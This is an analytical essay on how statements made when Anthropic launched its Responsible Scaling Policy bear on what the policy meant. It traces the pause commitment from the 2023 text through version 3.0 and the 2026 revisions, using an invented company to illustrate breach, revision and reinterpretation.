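# Launch-time explanations of AI safety policies as evidence of what the policies meant

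## AI safety policies and the explanations published with them

In an AI safety policy, a company that builds AI models sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one from a major developer on 19 September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI's policy is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies, four more joined later, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve that had done so. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, developed the idea of these policies under its former name, ARC Evals, and advised Anthropic on the first.

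Anthropic published a blog post about its policy the same day it released the policy. Over the following weeks, its executives discussed the policy in speeches and letters to governments, and its staff answered questions about it on internet forums. A launch-time explanation is a statement like these about what a policy means, made by the developer or its staff within about three months of publishing the policy or a new version of it.

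These statements matter because nobody outside the companies is responsible for deciding what a policy means. The developer writes the policy, applies it and interprets it when someone objects. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, points out that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a model is released. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But Anthropic complied with the California law by publishing a separate document, which Gallagher describes as significantly thinner than the RSP. Anyone who wants to know what the RSP promised in 2023 has to rely mostly on its text and what Anthropic said about it at the time.

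### How an if-then commitment works

The core of most safety policies is an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has capability X, the developer will have safeguard Y in place, delaying if necessary to do so. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explained it for a general audience in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

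Norwick, an invented company, has a policy that if one of its models can break into a water utility's control system without human help, it will release the model only with filters that reliably block requests to do so, and will delay the release until the filters work. The ability to break in is the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards, and the filters are the safeguard. In March, Norwick's testers find that a new model has this ability. The engineers need until June to get the filters working, so Norwick releases the model in June.

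Real policies have more parts. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR wanted a developer to name the capabilities it could not yet handle, the protections it relied on, its tests, its response if a model went past the limits (including readiness to pause), and a way for outsiders to check all this. It added that developers should not change the policy "in a rushed or opaque way". METR also suggested an escape clause, which lets a developer drop a commitment under stated conditions. The developer could keep scaling if it thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

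METR compared twelve companies' AI safety policies in 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development.

Thresholds are hard to test. Norwick cannot let its model loose on a real water utility. Karnofsky describes the same problem for weapons. The decisive experiment would give novices a model and basic equipment and see whether they produced a weapon, so testers use stand-ins such as biology questions instead. In the first version of the RSP, Anthropic (2023) tried to compensate by testing early. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power behind a model, adjusted for better training methods). It also aimed to have its tests trigger with a sixfold margin, so that a model in training would not cross the real threshold between tests.

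The tests still depend on phrases that someone has to interpret. Anthropic's policy had numbered tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each pairing a level of dangerous capability with required safeguards. A model belonged in ASL-3 if access to it would "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse". OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk, in the version METR compared, depends on whether a model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. A release worth a great deal of money can depend on how much risk counts as substantial or how much help counts as meaningful.

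### The kinds of explanation, from formal to informal

The three-month limit is a convention, but early explanations are better evidence because the people giving them remember what they meant, and the company does not yet know which reading will suit it when an important model is waiting for release. Anything after that period is a later explanation, and it deserves more suspicion once a dispute has begun. A document can be both kinds of explanation if it discusses more than one policy. Karnofsky (2026) published a long set of questions and answers, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the day Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026. His answers are a launch-time explanation of version 3.0 but a later explanation of the 2023 policy, which was by then more than two years old.

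The most formal kind of explanation is the announcement post, which the company publishes under its own name alongside the policy. Many readers go no further, so the post is the best evidence of what the company wanted the public to take away. It is weaker evidence of the policy's details. Anthropic's 2023 post gave "a very abbreviated summary" of the safety levels. In that summary, a model reached ASL-3 for autonomy if it showed "low-level autonomous capabilities", whereas the definition in the policy text was a 50% success rate across a list of tasks.

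An FAQ deals more directly with awkward cases, because it answers objections that the company expects or has already heard. Karnofsky's FAQ, for instance, includes the question of whether Anthropic could have kept the old policy until it needed the escape clause. The weakness of an FAQ is that the author picks the questions. Karnofsky also wrote in his own name, so his answers carry less authority than those in an official company FAQ would.

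The next kind of explanation is the written reply to a government, such as Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which the company wrote for the British government in 2023. *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan, 2023) is similar. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, submitted it to a US Senate forum on 6 December 2023, just inside the three months. Companies presumably check such papers carefully, since officials may base policy on them. The papers are particularly good evidence of what a company emphasized. Anthropic, for example, told the British government that its commitment to pause was perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the RSP. But a company writing to a government usually has a view on regulation to promote and a reason to make its voluntary measures look strong.

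A chief executive's speech carries the authority of the person in charge, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also had first-hand knowledge of the drafting. He told the governments at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 that he had written multiple drafts from scratch and had devised the system of safety levels. *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) gives the whole text, so readers don't have to rely on a listener's notes. Anthropic's *Policy Recap Q4 2023* lists the speech as remarks about the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), so the company would find it hard to dismiss the speech as private comments. However, the speech was short and written for a general audience, and some of its sentences are simpler than the rules they describe.

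In press coverage, a reporter comes between the company and the reader. City AM's *Anthropic founder calls for a 'race to the top' in AI safety* reports remarks that Kaplan made at a conference in October 2023. The reporter quoted Kaplan directly on the "race to the top" but paraphrased the policy as a set of commitments "that they say all their systems will adhere to". The quotation is evidence of what Kaplan said, but the paraphrase shows only what a City AM reader might have believed about the policy, and it would be a mistake to infer Anthropic's meaning from its wording. Long interviews are better evidence, but they often come late. 80,000 Hours interviewed Anthropic's Nick Joseph for its podcast in 2024, after OpenAI and DeepMind had also published policies, so the interview is a later explanation of the 2023 text.

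Someone who helped write a policy may also post about it under their own name. Hubinger (2023) began *RSPs are pauses done right* by disclosing that he worked at Anthropic and had been involved in drafting its RSP. Such posts are useful for the reasoning behind a policy, which official documents tend to leave out, but they have little authority as statements of the company's position. Hubinger wrote in the comments on his post that his thoughts did "not necessarily represent Anthropic's thoughts on anything".

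Staff comments are even more casual, and sometimes more precise. An Anthropic employee posted a copy of the announcement on the forum LessWrong, titled *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. A reader asked in the comments what would happen if a released model turned out to be riskier than the company had thought, after businesses had come to depend on it. A staff reply said that Anthropic would try very hard to avoid this, and quoted the paragraph of the policy that covers it. The announcement contains nothing that specific, but nothing suggests that anyone else at the company approved the comment before it was posted.

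Private conversations are at the bottom of the scale. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had said "on more than a dozen occasions" that the RSP bound the company to a mast. Karnofsky, replying to similar complaints in the same discussion, was surprised at how few "tangible specifics" he had seen about who promised what. Both can be right. A remembered conversation is poor evidence of exact wording, but decent evidence that a particular person believed something and acted on it. That is what matters for reliance, such as taking a job or holding back criticism because one expects a promise to hold. The commenter's conversations also stretched over several years, so many were probably not launch-time explanations.

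### Breach, revision, reinterpretation and correction

People who accuse a company of going back on its safety policy can mean different things, and Norwick's water-utility rule helps distinguish these meanings.

Suppose Norwick releases the model in March with no filters and offers no excuse. That is a breach, because the policy is in force, the model has crossed the threshold, and the company has not done what it said it would do.

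Suppose that Norwick's board replaces the policy in April with a version that requires only a warning to users, and the company releases the model in May. This is a revision, and anyone can compare the old text with the new. Revisions are routine. All twelve policies METR compared provide for them, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's RSP, up to 3.4. The 2023 text required the board to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the text of version 3.0, includes a dated changelog. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the most significant update yet because it dropped the commitment to pause. A revision that follows the policy's rules for changes does not breach the text, though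 people who relied on the old version may still feel that the company broke its word.

Reinterpretation changes a policy's meaning without changing its wording. Norwick releases the model in March without filters and explains that "without human help" meant without a person even starting the program. Because a tester had started it, Norwick argues, the model never crossed the threshold. Changelogs don't record this kind of change. In October 2023, one commenter under Hubinger's post feared that safety advocates would take a policy to imply a later pause, and that the labs would "decide not to interpret things that way" when the time came to pause. Hubinger agreed that the concern was serious. Critics suspected something similar when OpenAI defended a release in February 2026 by calling its framework's wording "ambiguous".

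Correcting a misreading can look much the same from outside. Newspapers report that Norwick will stop all its research if a model proves dangerous, and Norwick replies that its policy only ever delayed releases. If the reply is accurate, the newspapers were wrong and the policy hasn't changed. Such a correction is more convincing when it loses the company some goodwill than when it comes just as the old reading becomes burdensome. In the thread under *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an outside commenter warned, well before version 3.0, that Anthropic's launch sentence about pausing might be "technically true" and still mislead people, since the company could revise the policy. The commenter said clarifying statements would be welcome.

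A company accused of reinterpreting its policy will nearly always say that it is correcting a misunderstanding. The policy's text alone can't show whether this is true, because the text is the same either way and the two sides already read it differently. Statements the company made at launch can sometimes settle the question. If Norwick said in its announcement that merely starting the program did not count as human help, the March reading is new. If the announcement already gave the narrow reading, the critics have misread the policy. If nobody at Norwick addressed the point at launch, the record supports neither side.

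Gallagher sorts recent disputes differently, into evading, ignoring and changing the rules. These categories work as a list of complaints, but they leave out companies that are right about their own policies, and they overlap. She lists a release by xAI under ignoring the rules, although xAI argued that its honesty threshold did not apply to a coding model, which is a claim about what the rule meant. A single episode can also involve more than one kind of dispute. In February 2026 Anthropic openly revised its policy, and Karnofsky wrote at the same time that he had not expected people to see the old one as a hard unilateral commitment. Someone could accept the revision and still dispute that account of the old text.

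### Two questions and three views

One question in all of these disputes is how much weight to give a launch-time explanation against the policy text. The answer may depend on how the text falls short. The text may be silent, as Norwick's is on whether a trial with a hundred business customers counts as a release. It may contradict the explanation, as it would if Norwick's announcement promised to stop training and the policy only delayed release. Or it may be ambiguous. A real example comes from the week of Anthropic's launch, when commenters on LessWrong disagreed over whether the company had promised to put certain security measures in place before training more dangerous models, partly because the appendix on security used "labs should" where one of them expected "we will".

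The other question is whether a company may later disown an explanation. Norwick's next chief executive might want to dismiss the announcement as imprecise marketing, or an engineer's forum comment as personal opinion.

There are three main views on how to interpret an AI safety policy. On the strictest, only the policy text binds, including its provisions for change, and an explanation can at most clarify ambiguous wording. Others hold a company to what it told people at launch, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that it must answer for a broken promise even if breaking it was right. A third group interprets early policies by their purpose, as first attempts at a new kind of risk management. Karnofsky describes the 2023 RSP in much this way, calling it a "v1" that he always expected to change.

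## What Anthropic said about pausing in 2023 and what it changed in 2026

The dispute over Anthropic's pause commitment is about a few passages that the company wrote, explained and replaced between September 2023 and February 2026. The order of the documents matters because Anthropic described its earlier promises in several later ones, not always in the same way.

### The policy text of September 2023

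Anthropic put the commitment on the second page. After introducing the AI Safety Levels, the company wrote that its promise to follow them implied a further commitment, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of its models if its ability to scale ever outstripped its ability to comply with the safety procedures for the level in question. A footnote defined scaling as increasing the capabilities of AI systems through more computing power or better algorithms, so Anthropic could not have avoided a pause by improving its algorithms instead of adding computing power.

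The "and/or" is there because the policy had two kinds of safeguard. Containment measures dealt with the danger of merely possessing a powerful model, mainly theft, and governed whether Anthropic could continue training. Deployment measures dealt with misuse by users and governed whether Anthropic could deploy the model, even internally. Anthropic would therefore have to stop training if its security was poor, even if its misuse filters were good, but if only the filters were poor, it could keep training and would have to delay the release.

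On page four, Anthropic restated the commitment in plainer words, saying it would "pause training before a model's capability level outstrips the Containment Measures" it had in place. On page five, it predicted that the ASL-3 requirements would be "difficult, binding constraints" and might become relevant within a year or two.

Most of the detail comes in a list of steps for when a model did well enough on a test to trigger a warning. If the containment measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue. If they were not, it would pause training and then work out how dangerous the model was. What it did next depended on the answer:

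- If the test had been too cautious and the model was nowhere near the next level, Anthropic would write new tests, update the policy through the board and resume training.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
- If the model had already passed into the next level, Anthropic would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Senior staff, including the chief executive, would decide whether the danger justified deleting them.
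- If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop supplying it to new customers and check the existing uses for serious risks. It did not expect to have to withdraw the model in most cases.

The policy set no limit on how long a pause could last. Anthropic acknowledged that the higher levels might sometimes require research breakthroughs, so a pause could have been long. It promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training", or an extended delay before release. During a pause, it would work on the missing safeguards, and its partners would keep access to the models they already had.

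Anthropic could change the policy with its board's approval after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and it promised to publish any change before acting on it. It expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a safety level or adjusting the tests. It described one situation in which it could imagine "a substantial loosening of these restrictions", an "extreme emergency" such as a clearly bad actor, for example a rogue state, scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent unless someone stopped it. AI also had to be useful in the defense. Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would present its case publicly as far as possible.

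This exception was narrower than METR's escape clause, which covered any rival whose progress the developer considered unacceptably dangerous. Anthropic's text contains nothing about an ordinary competitor that is ahead and less careful.

Footnote 5 is about the baseline for measuring risk, not competition, though it does mention other companies' models. The baseline was what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, and Anthropic allowed for it to change. If defenses against biological attack improved, or dangerous information became easier to find, a model might drop back from ASL-3 to ASL-2. But Anthropic wrote that other language models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to", and it ruled out counting rivals' models as part of that easily found information to avoid a "race to the bottom".

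Suppose a rival of Norwick, the invented company, has already released a model that can break into water utilities, so Norwick's new model adds little to the danger the utilities face. Under a rule like footnote 5, Norwick must still treat its model as dangerous and apply the safeguards. In Anthropic's 2023 text, only the emergency exception, not footnote 5, covers whether a company may lower those safeguards because a reckless rival is getting ahead.

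### What people heard that autumn

Anthropic discussed pausing in one sentence of the announcement post, writing that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires" it to "temporarily pause training" of stronger models if scaling gets ahead of its ability to follow the safety procedures. "Implicitly" matches the policy text, where the pause also follows from the safety levels. The policy's sentence on pausing does not include "temporarily", but the pause is temporary by design because it ends when the safeguards are ready.

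The post then said that such a system would give Anthropic a direct incentive to solve safety problems, since solving them would allow further scaling, and that Anthropic could use its best models from the level below to help. It assured customers that the policy would not alter current uses of Claude or disrupt Anthropic's products, and compared the policy to the testing that cars and aircraft go through before they reach the market. Near the end, it described the commitments as "our current best guess, and an early iteration that we will build on", and said that rapid iteration and course correction would "almost certainly be necessary". The post mentioned the board's role in approving changes, but not the emergency exception or the promise to plan finances for a pause.

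Evan Hubinger wrote about pausing at much greater length in October. His post, *RSPs are pauses done right*, replied to people campaigning for a general pause in AI development. He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign for companies to write that condition into their policies. In his plan, AI companies would commit "to stop scaling when particular capabilities benchmarks are hit" and would resume only when they met particular safety targets. Governments would then turn these commitments into regulation. Eventually, companies with models that might be capable of taking over would have to show that they understood the models well enough to rule out hidden bad intentions. Companies that couldn't show this would have to wait until the science had advanced enough to make it possible.

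Hubinger also argued that companies might agree to this because the strictest conditions would apply only to future models, and companies give up possible future profits more willingly than present ones. He thought voluntary commitments would make it easier for the government to deal with companies that refused, because if 80% of companies had committed to safety standards and the rest were "charging ahead recklessly", the solution would be obvious. He did not make the first companies' promises depend on the others joining. But he was writing about AI companies in general, and he called his plan "one particular story of success", which he did not expect to happen by default.

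City AM reported that Kaplan, speaking at a Bloomberg conference in late October, hoped competitors would embrace similar policies, so that "we'll all be racing to develop technology that's more reliable". He also warned that people could get around the guardrails on Claude, ChatGPT and "basically every AI model out there". City AM reported nothing from him about pausing.

Anthropic was much more direct with the British government. In its written reply that October, it called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and repeated the wording from the policy's second page almost exactly. It described the RSP as a set of protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting". Here "unilaterally" means that Anthropic adopted the policy without waiting for anyone else, which leaves open whether it would stick to the policy if nobody followed. The reply copies several paragraphs from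 the announcement post nearly word for word, including the sentence with "implicitly requires", but its account of the RSP omits the paragraph about a "current best guess".

At the UK's AI Safety Summit at the start of November, Dario Amodei told governments that each safety level had an if-then structure. If a system showed certain dangerous capabilities, "we will not deploy it or train more powerful models" until certain safeguards were in place. This is a pause in substance, though he did not use the word. He also advised other companies to build their policies into product and research plans, so that staff would expect a missed safety deadline to affect the company's ability to continue training and to ship products on time. He said Anthropic's security and safety teams had greatly increased their hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3.

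Amodei mentioned no exception for emergencies or rivals. He called the policy "a formal directive of its board", but he also described it as a prototype for regulation and "just a first attempt at addressing a difficult problem". He said it was almost certainly imperfect and expected Anthropic to learn a lot from carrying it out.

| Who and when (2023) | On pausing | Did it depend on rivals? | Did they reserve the right to change it? |
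|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy text, 19 September | Anthropic commits to pause scaling and/or delay deployment when safeguards fall behind | Only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state's reckless scaling | Yes, with board approval after consulting the Trust |
| Anthropic, announcement post, 19 September | The safety levels "implicitly" require a temporary pause in training | Not mentioned | Yes: "current best guess", with course correction almost certain |
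| Hubinger, *RSPs are pauses done right*, October | Companies stop at set capabilities and resume when they meet safety targets | Not a condition; governments deal with companies that refuse | Not directly; he offers one possible "story of success" |
| Kaplan, quoted in City AM, October | Nothing reported | He hopes competitors will adopt similar policies | Nothing reported |
| Anthropic, reply to the British government, October | The pause commitment is perhaps the "most notable aspect" | Anthropic adopts the policy "unilaterally" and hopes others follow | Not in its account of the RSP |
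| Amodei, summit remarks, November | No deployment and no training of more powerful models until safeguards are in place | Not mentioned | In effect: a "first attempt" that Anthropic expects to learn from |

### The second version, October 2024

About a year later, Anthropic replaced the whole text with version 2.0, which opens by describing the 2023 policy as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that would keep risks below acceptable levels. Although this explanation came after the 2023 text, it appears in a formal policy that the board approved. The description does not include the terms "implicitly" or "best guess".

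Anthropic made the same point to the public that day. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the new version as more flexible but also said, "As before, we maintain our core commitment", which was not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The post also named Kaplan as the new Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy.

In the new text, Anthropic changed what would lead to a pause. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures. These had to give the same assurance but could be quicker or simpler, such as blocking some of the model's answers or storing its weights on an isolated network. If interim measures were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, though it thought this would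 rarely be necessary. Meanwhile, it would not train another equally or more capable model. If a model in training became as capable as the one that needed the safeguards, Anthropic would "pause training" until the ASL-3 security standard was in place and the company had established that it was sufficient for the model.

Version 2.0 was stricter in one way, because if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. But version 2.0 dropped the promise to plan finances for a pause. The closest promise it contains is to "set expectations with internal stakeholders about the potential for such pauses". The changelog lists several changes to the procedural commitments, but not this one.

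The new clause about competitors is in footnote 18, attached to the sentence on how the company changes its policy. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed, or was about to cross, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. It would do this "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

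Williams and Freund compare the 2024 clause with the 2023 emergency exception and conclude that Anthropic had broadened it. The clause no longer referred to a rogue state or an imminent global catastrophe, and any careless frontier developer could now trigger it. The reason for loosening restrictions had also changed, from the idea that AI might help defend against the bad actor to the idea that one more dangerous model would make little difference. Anthropic didn't mention the clause in its announcement or in the changelog.

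Footnotes 5 and 18 apply at different points, although the logic of footnote 18 looks like what footnote 5 had ruled out. Version 2.0 still measured dangerous capability against a fixed baseline, the online resources of 2023, so a rival's model could not change the threshold. If Norwick had both rules, it would have to admit that its model could break into water utilities even if a rival's model already could. It could then release the model with weaker filters than its policy had originally required.

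In version 2.0, Anthropic also gave the Responsible Scaling Officer the job of making judgment calls about what the policy meant, which the 2023 list of that officer's duties had not included. Where the text was "unintentionally ambiguous", the company would follow the judgment of that officer or the chief executive and aim to clear up the ambiguity in the next update.

In notes published alongside version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic reported how well it had followed the old version during the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some placeholder tests without updating the policy, although the 2023 text could be read as requiring an update. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls posed minimal risk, but it listed them as cases where it "fell short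 of meeting the full letter" of the requirements.

In early 2025, a commenter on Hubinger's post *RSPs are pauses done right* objected that voluntary policies were unlikely to make companies pause unilaterally until they reached a reasonable level of safety, and that the post should have emphasized this. Hubinger replied that the post did emphasize it "about as strongly as is possible", since government regulation was the second step of his plan. The commenter answered that the title still implied a conclusion that wasn't quite right.

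Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March it dropped its promise to define each new level of tests in advance, and in May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. It recorded no change to its rules on pausing in either changelog.

### Version 3 and Kaplan's explanation

By early 2026 Anthropic was finding it hard to apply one of its thresholds, which was about whether a model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to make an affirmative case, an argument that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments that were more subjective than it would like. It published a report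 on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

Version 3.0 followed two weeks later. Anthropic said in the introduction that it was changing its approach because of a collective action problem, in which the overall danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

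The introduction also says the earlier policy committed Anthropic to safeguards that would keep the risks from its own models acceptable, "without regard to whether" its competitors did likewise. This is hard to reconcile with footnote 18 of version 2.0, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor did not have equivalent ones. Williams and Freund take the footnote to mean that all the old commitments were "conditional in principle".

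In February 2026, Anthropic removed the general commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards, the rule that it would pause training until its security was ready, and the safety levels for future models. It kept the ASL-3 protections already in place.

Anthropic split the safeguards for more dangerous models into two columns, one for what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and one for what it thinks the whole industry would need to do to keep the risk low. It wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For AI that could automate the work of large research teams, for example, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, keep and analyze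 logs of all critical development work, test its models for bad tendencies and publish what it finds.

To keep this work moving, Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic grades itself on them publicly. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes one that the company set in February. By January 2027, it aimed to be at least as good as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty program at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters. It built an automated system, compared the system's findings with those from bounties run between April and September, and marked the goal as complete on 6 October.

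Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether and why the benefits of its models justify the risks. In these reports, it may argue that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. If it relies on that argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must describe how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

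Version 3.0 still promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on Anthropic's competitors. The promises are in an appendix and apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined in February as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. That promise holds only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careless.

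Williams and Freund write that Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards and would lower them only if competitors did not keep up, whereas it now starts lower and will go higher only if others do or if it has a clear lead. Another reason for the change, they report, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. They find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even the commitments it still makes unilaterally.

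TIME broke the news on 24 February, the day version 3.0 took effect, in an article headed "Exclusive: Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge". Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), a wiki entry that indexes the article, reproduces its opening, which called the pause commitment the "central pledge" of the policy. The entry also includes Kaplan's explanation that, with AI advancing so quickly, Anthropic didn't feel that it made sense "to make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Futurism carried another of his remarks to TIME, that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

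Kaplan was explaining why the company no longer wanted the commitment. He did not dispute in these remarks that there had been one, and his phrase "unilateral commitments" suggests that he thought the old policy contained some. The same day, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky instead stressed that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though he granted that it had been easy to get the impression of a company binding itself to the mast.

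Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old policy as a "binary trigger", under which Anthropic would stop training at a given threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. This oversimplifies the text that version 3.0 replaced. Anthropic had required itself to have particular safeguards in place, a much weaker standard than certainty, and had allowed interim measures when those safeguards were late.

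### Since February 2026

Readers of version 3.0 soon asked whether Anthropic could still pause when its policy did not require it to. With version 3.1 in April, Anthropic explained that it could pause whenever it thought appropriate, and that this had also been true under version 3.0. It called the change a clarification, but the wording it added to the appendix goes slightly further by including a statement of intent, that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer, even in cases the appendix does not cover.

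Anthropic has also rewritten the definition of a highly capable model, which determines when its promises to delay apply. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, a model counts as highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost. The definition is also met if the rate of AI progress doubles and the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automated research. Anthropic would not consider this second condition met if AI tools were dramatically speeding up research but other factors slowed it down enough to keep overall progress level. Version 3.4 is still the latest on the company's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026.

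On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. Dario Amodei had announced the pause in an essay that day.

The reason is close to the one Anthropic gave for its pause commitment in 2023, but it presents the decision as a voluntary step. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not get there first. He believed AI could be built safely, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He still wanted the industry to slow down, and proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems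 could improve themselves. He described Anthropic's own measures as "voluntary and unilateral actions" that were first steps towards following such a law, and said the company hoped to formalize these measures over time.

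## The view that only the policy text binds

In September 2023, Anthropic's board approved the policy itself, not a blog post or speech. Anthropic (2023) announced the board's formal approval, linked to the full text and referred readers to it for the definitions and safeguards. Anyone could read exactly what the company had promised, for free, on the day of the announcement.

Summaries also omit details. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that it would not deploy an ASL-3 model that showed "any meaningful catastrophic misuse risk" when world-class experts attacked it. The detailed part of the policy required that the experts fail to extract information that "significantly enables catastrophic misuse", and Anthropic expected them to spend at least many dozens of hours on each topic. Somebody deciding whether to release a model needs the detailed wording. But the policy has its own summary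 a few pages earlier, where the condition is that testing "finds no risk of catastrophe", which is stricter than either of the other two. So someone who reads only the policy text still has to decide which passage governs.

Anthropic labeled only the announcement's list of safety levels "a very abbreviated summary". The sentence about pausing comes after the list and is close to the policy's wording, so the label is a poor reason to discount it.

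A better argument is that an employee's comment has no authority to change the policy. Suppose an engineer at Norwick, the invented company, writes on a forum that the filters in its water-utility rule don't really matter for smaller models. Nobody would think the engineer had loosened the policy. By the same logic, an engineer who writes that Norwick will never release such a model, with or without filters, hasn't tightened it. The 2023 text required Anthropic to record any update in the document before acting on it, so a comment thread alone couldn't change the policy. This also protects outsiders, because an executive can't weaken the policy by interpreting it narrowly in an interview.

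Written texts are also easier to check than memories. In the comments on Zvi's post about version 3.0, two people argued over whether the well-known critic Eliezer Yudkowsky had predicted in a 2024 conversation that Anthropic's policy would fail. One distrusted recollections of the conversation because the witness had a conflict of interest, memories fade in two years and nobody had the exact words. The other replied that a prediction made loudly to more than thirty people is good evidence, and that asking two or three of them would help a lot. These doubts don't apply to the announcement or to Amodei's prepared remarks, which are in writing, as the policy is.

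### Updating and violating

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, posted the announcement on LessWrong in 2023. One of his personal red lines for continuing to trust the company is a severe or willful violation of the RSP, or misleading the public about it. After version 3.0 came out, a commenter asked why the new version didn't cross that line. Hatfield-Dodds, who gives his views as his own, answered that "updating and violating a policy are completely different actions". His examples of what would count as violations were all based on the new text. They included going ahead without approval from the board and the Trust on the grounds that a model adds little risk, putting knowingly misleading content in a Risk Report, and retaliating against someone who reports noncompliance.

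He distinguishes a revision from a breach, and the distinction depends on the amendment clause. Anthropic promised to follow a policy that included a procedure for changing it, so it kept its promise by using that procedure. The 2023 text gave readers plenty of warning. Anthropic wrote that updates would include "course corrections to existing levels and safety measures" as well as new levels, and that the testing rules, like the rest of the policy, "can and likely will be amended".

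But in the same clause, Anthropic predicted that most changes would be incremental, and the one substantial loosening it described was for an extreme emergency. Removing the general commitment to pause was not incremental, and Anthropic did not claim that a rogue state was about to cause a catastrophe. The forum user aysja argued that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the if-then commitments altogether. Zvi agreed, and pointed out that version 1.0 had set a much higher bar for changing commitments than Anthropic eventually applied.

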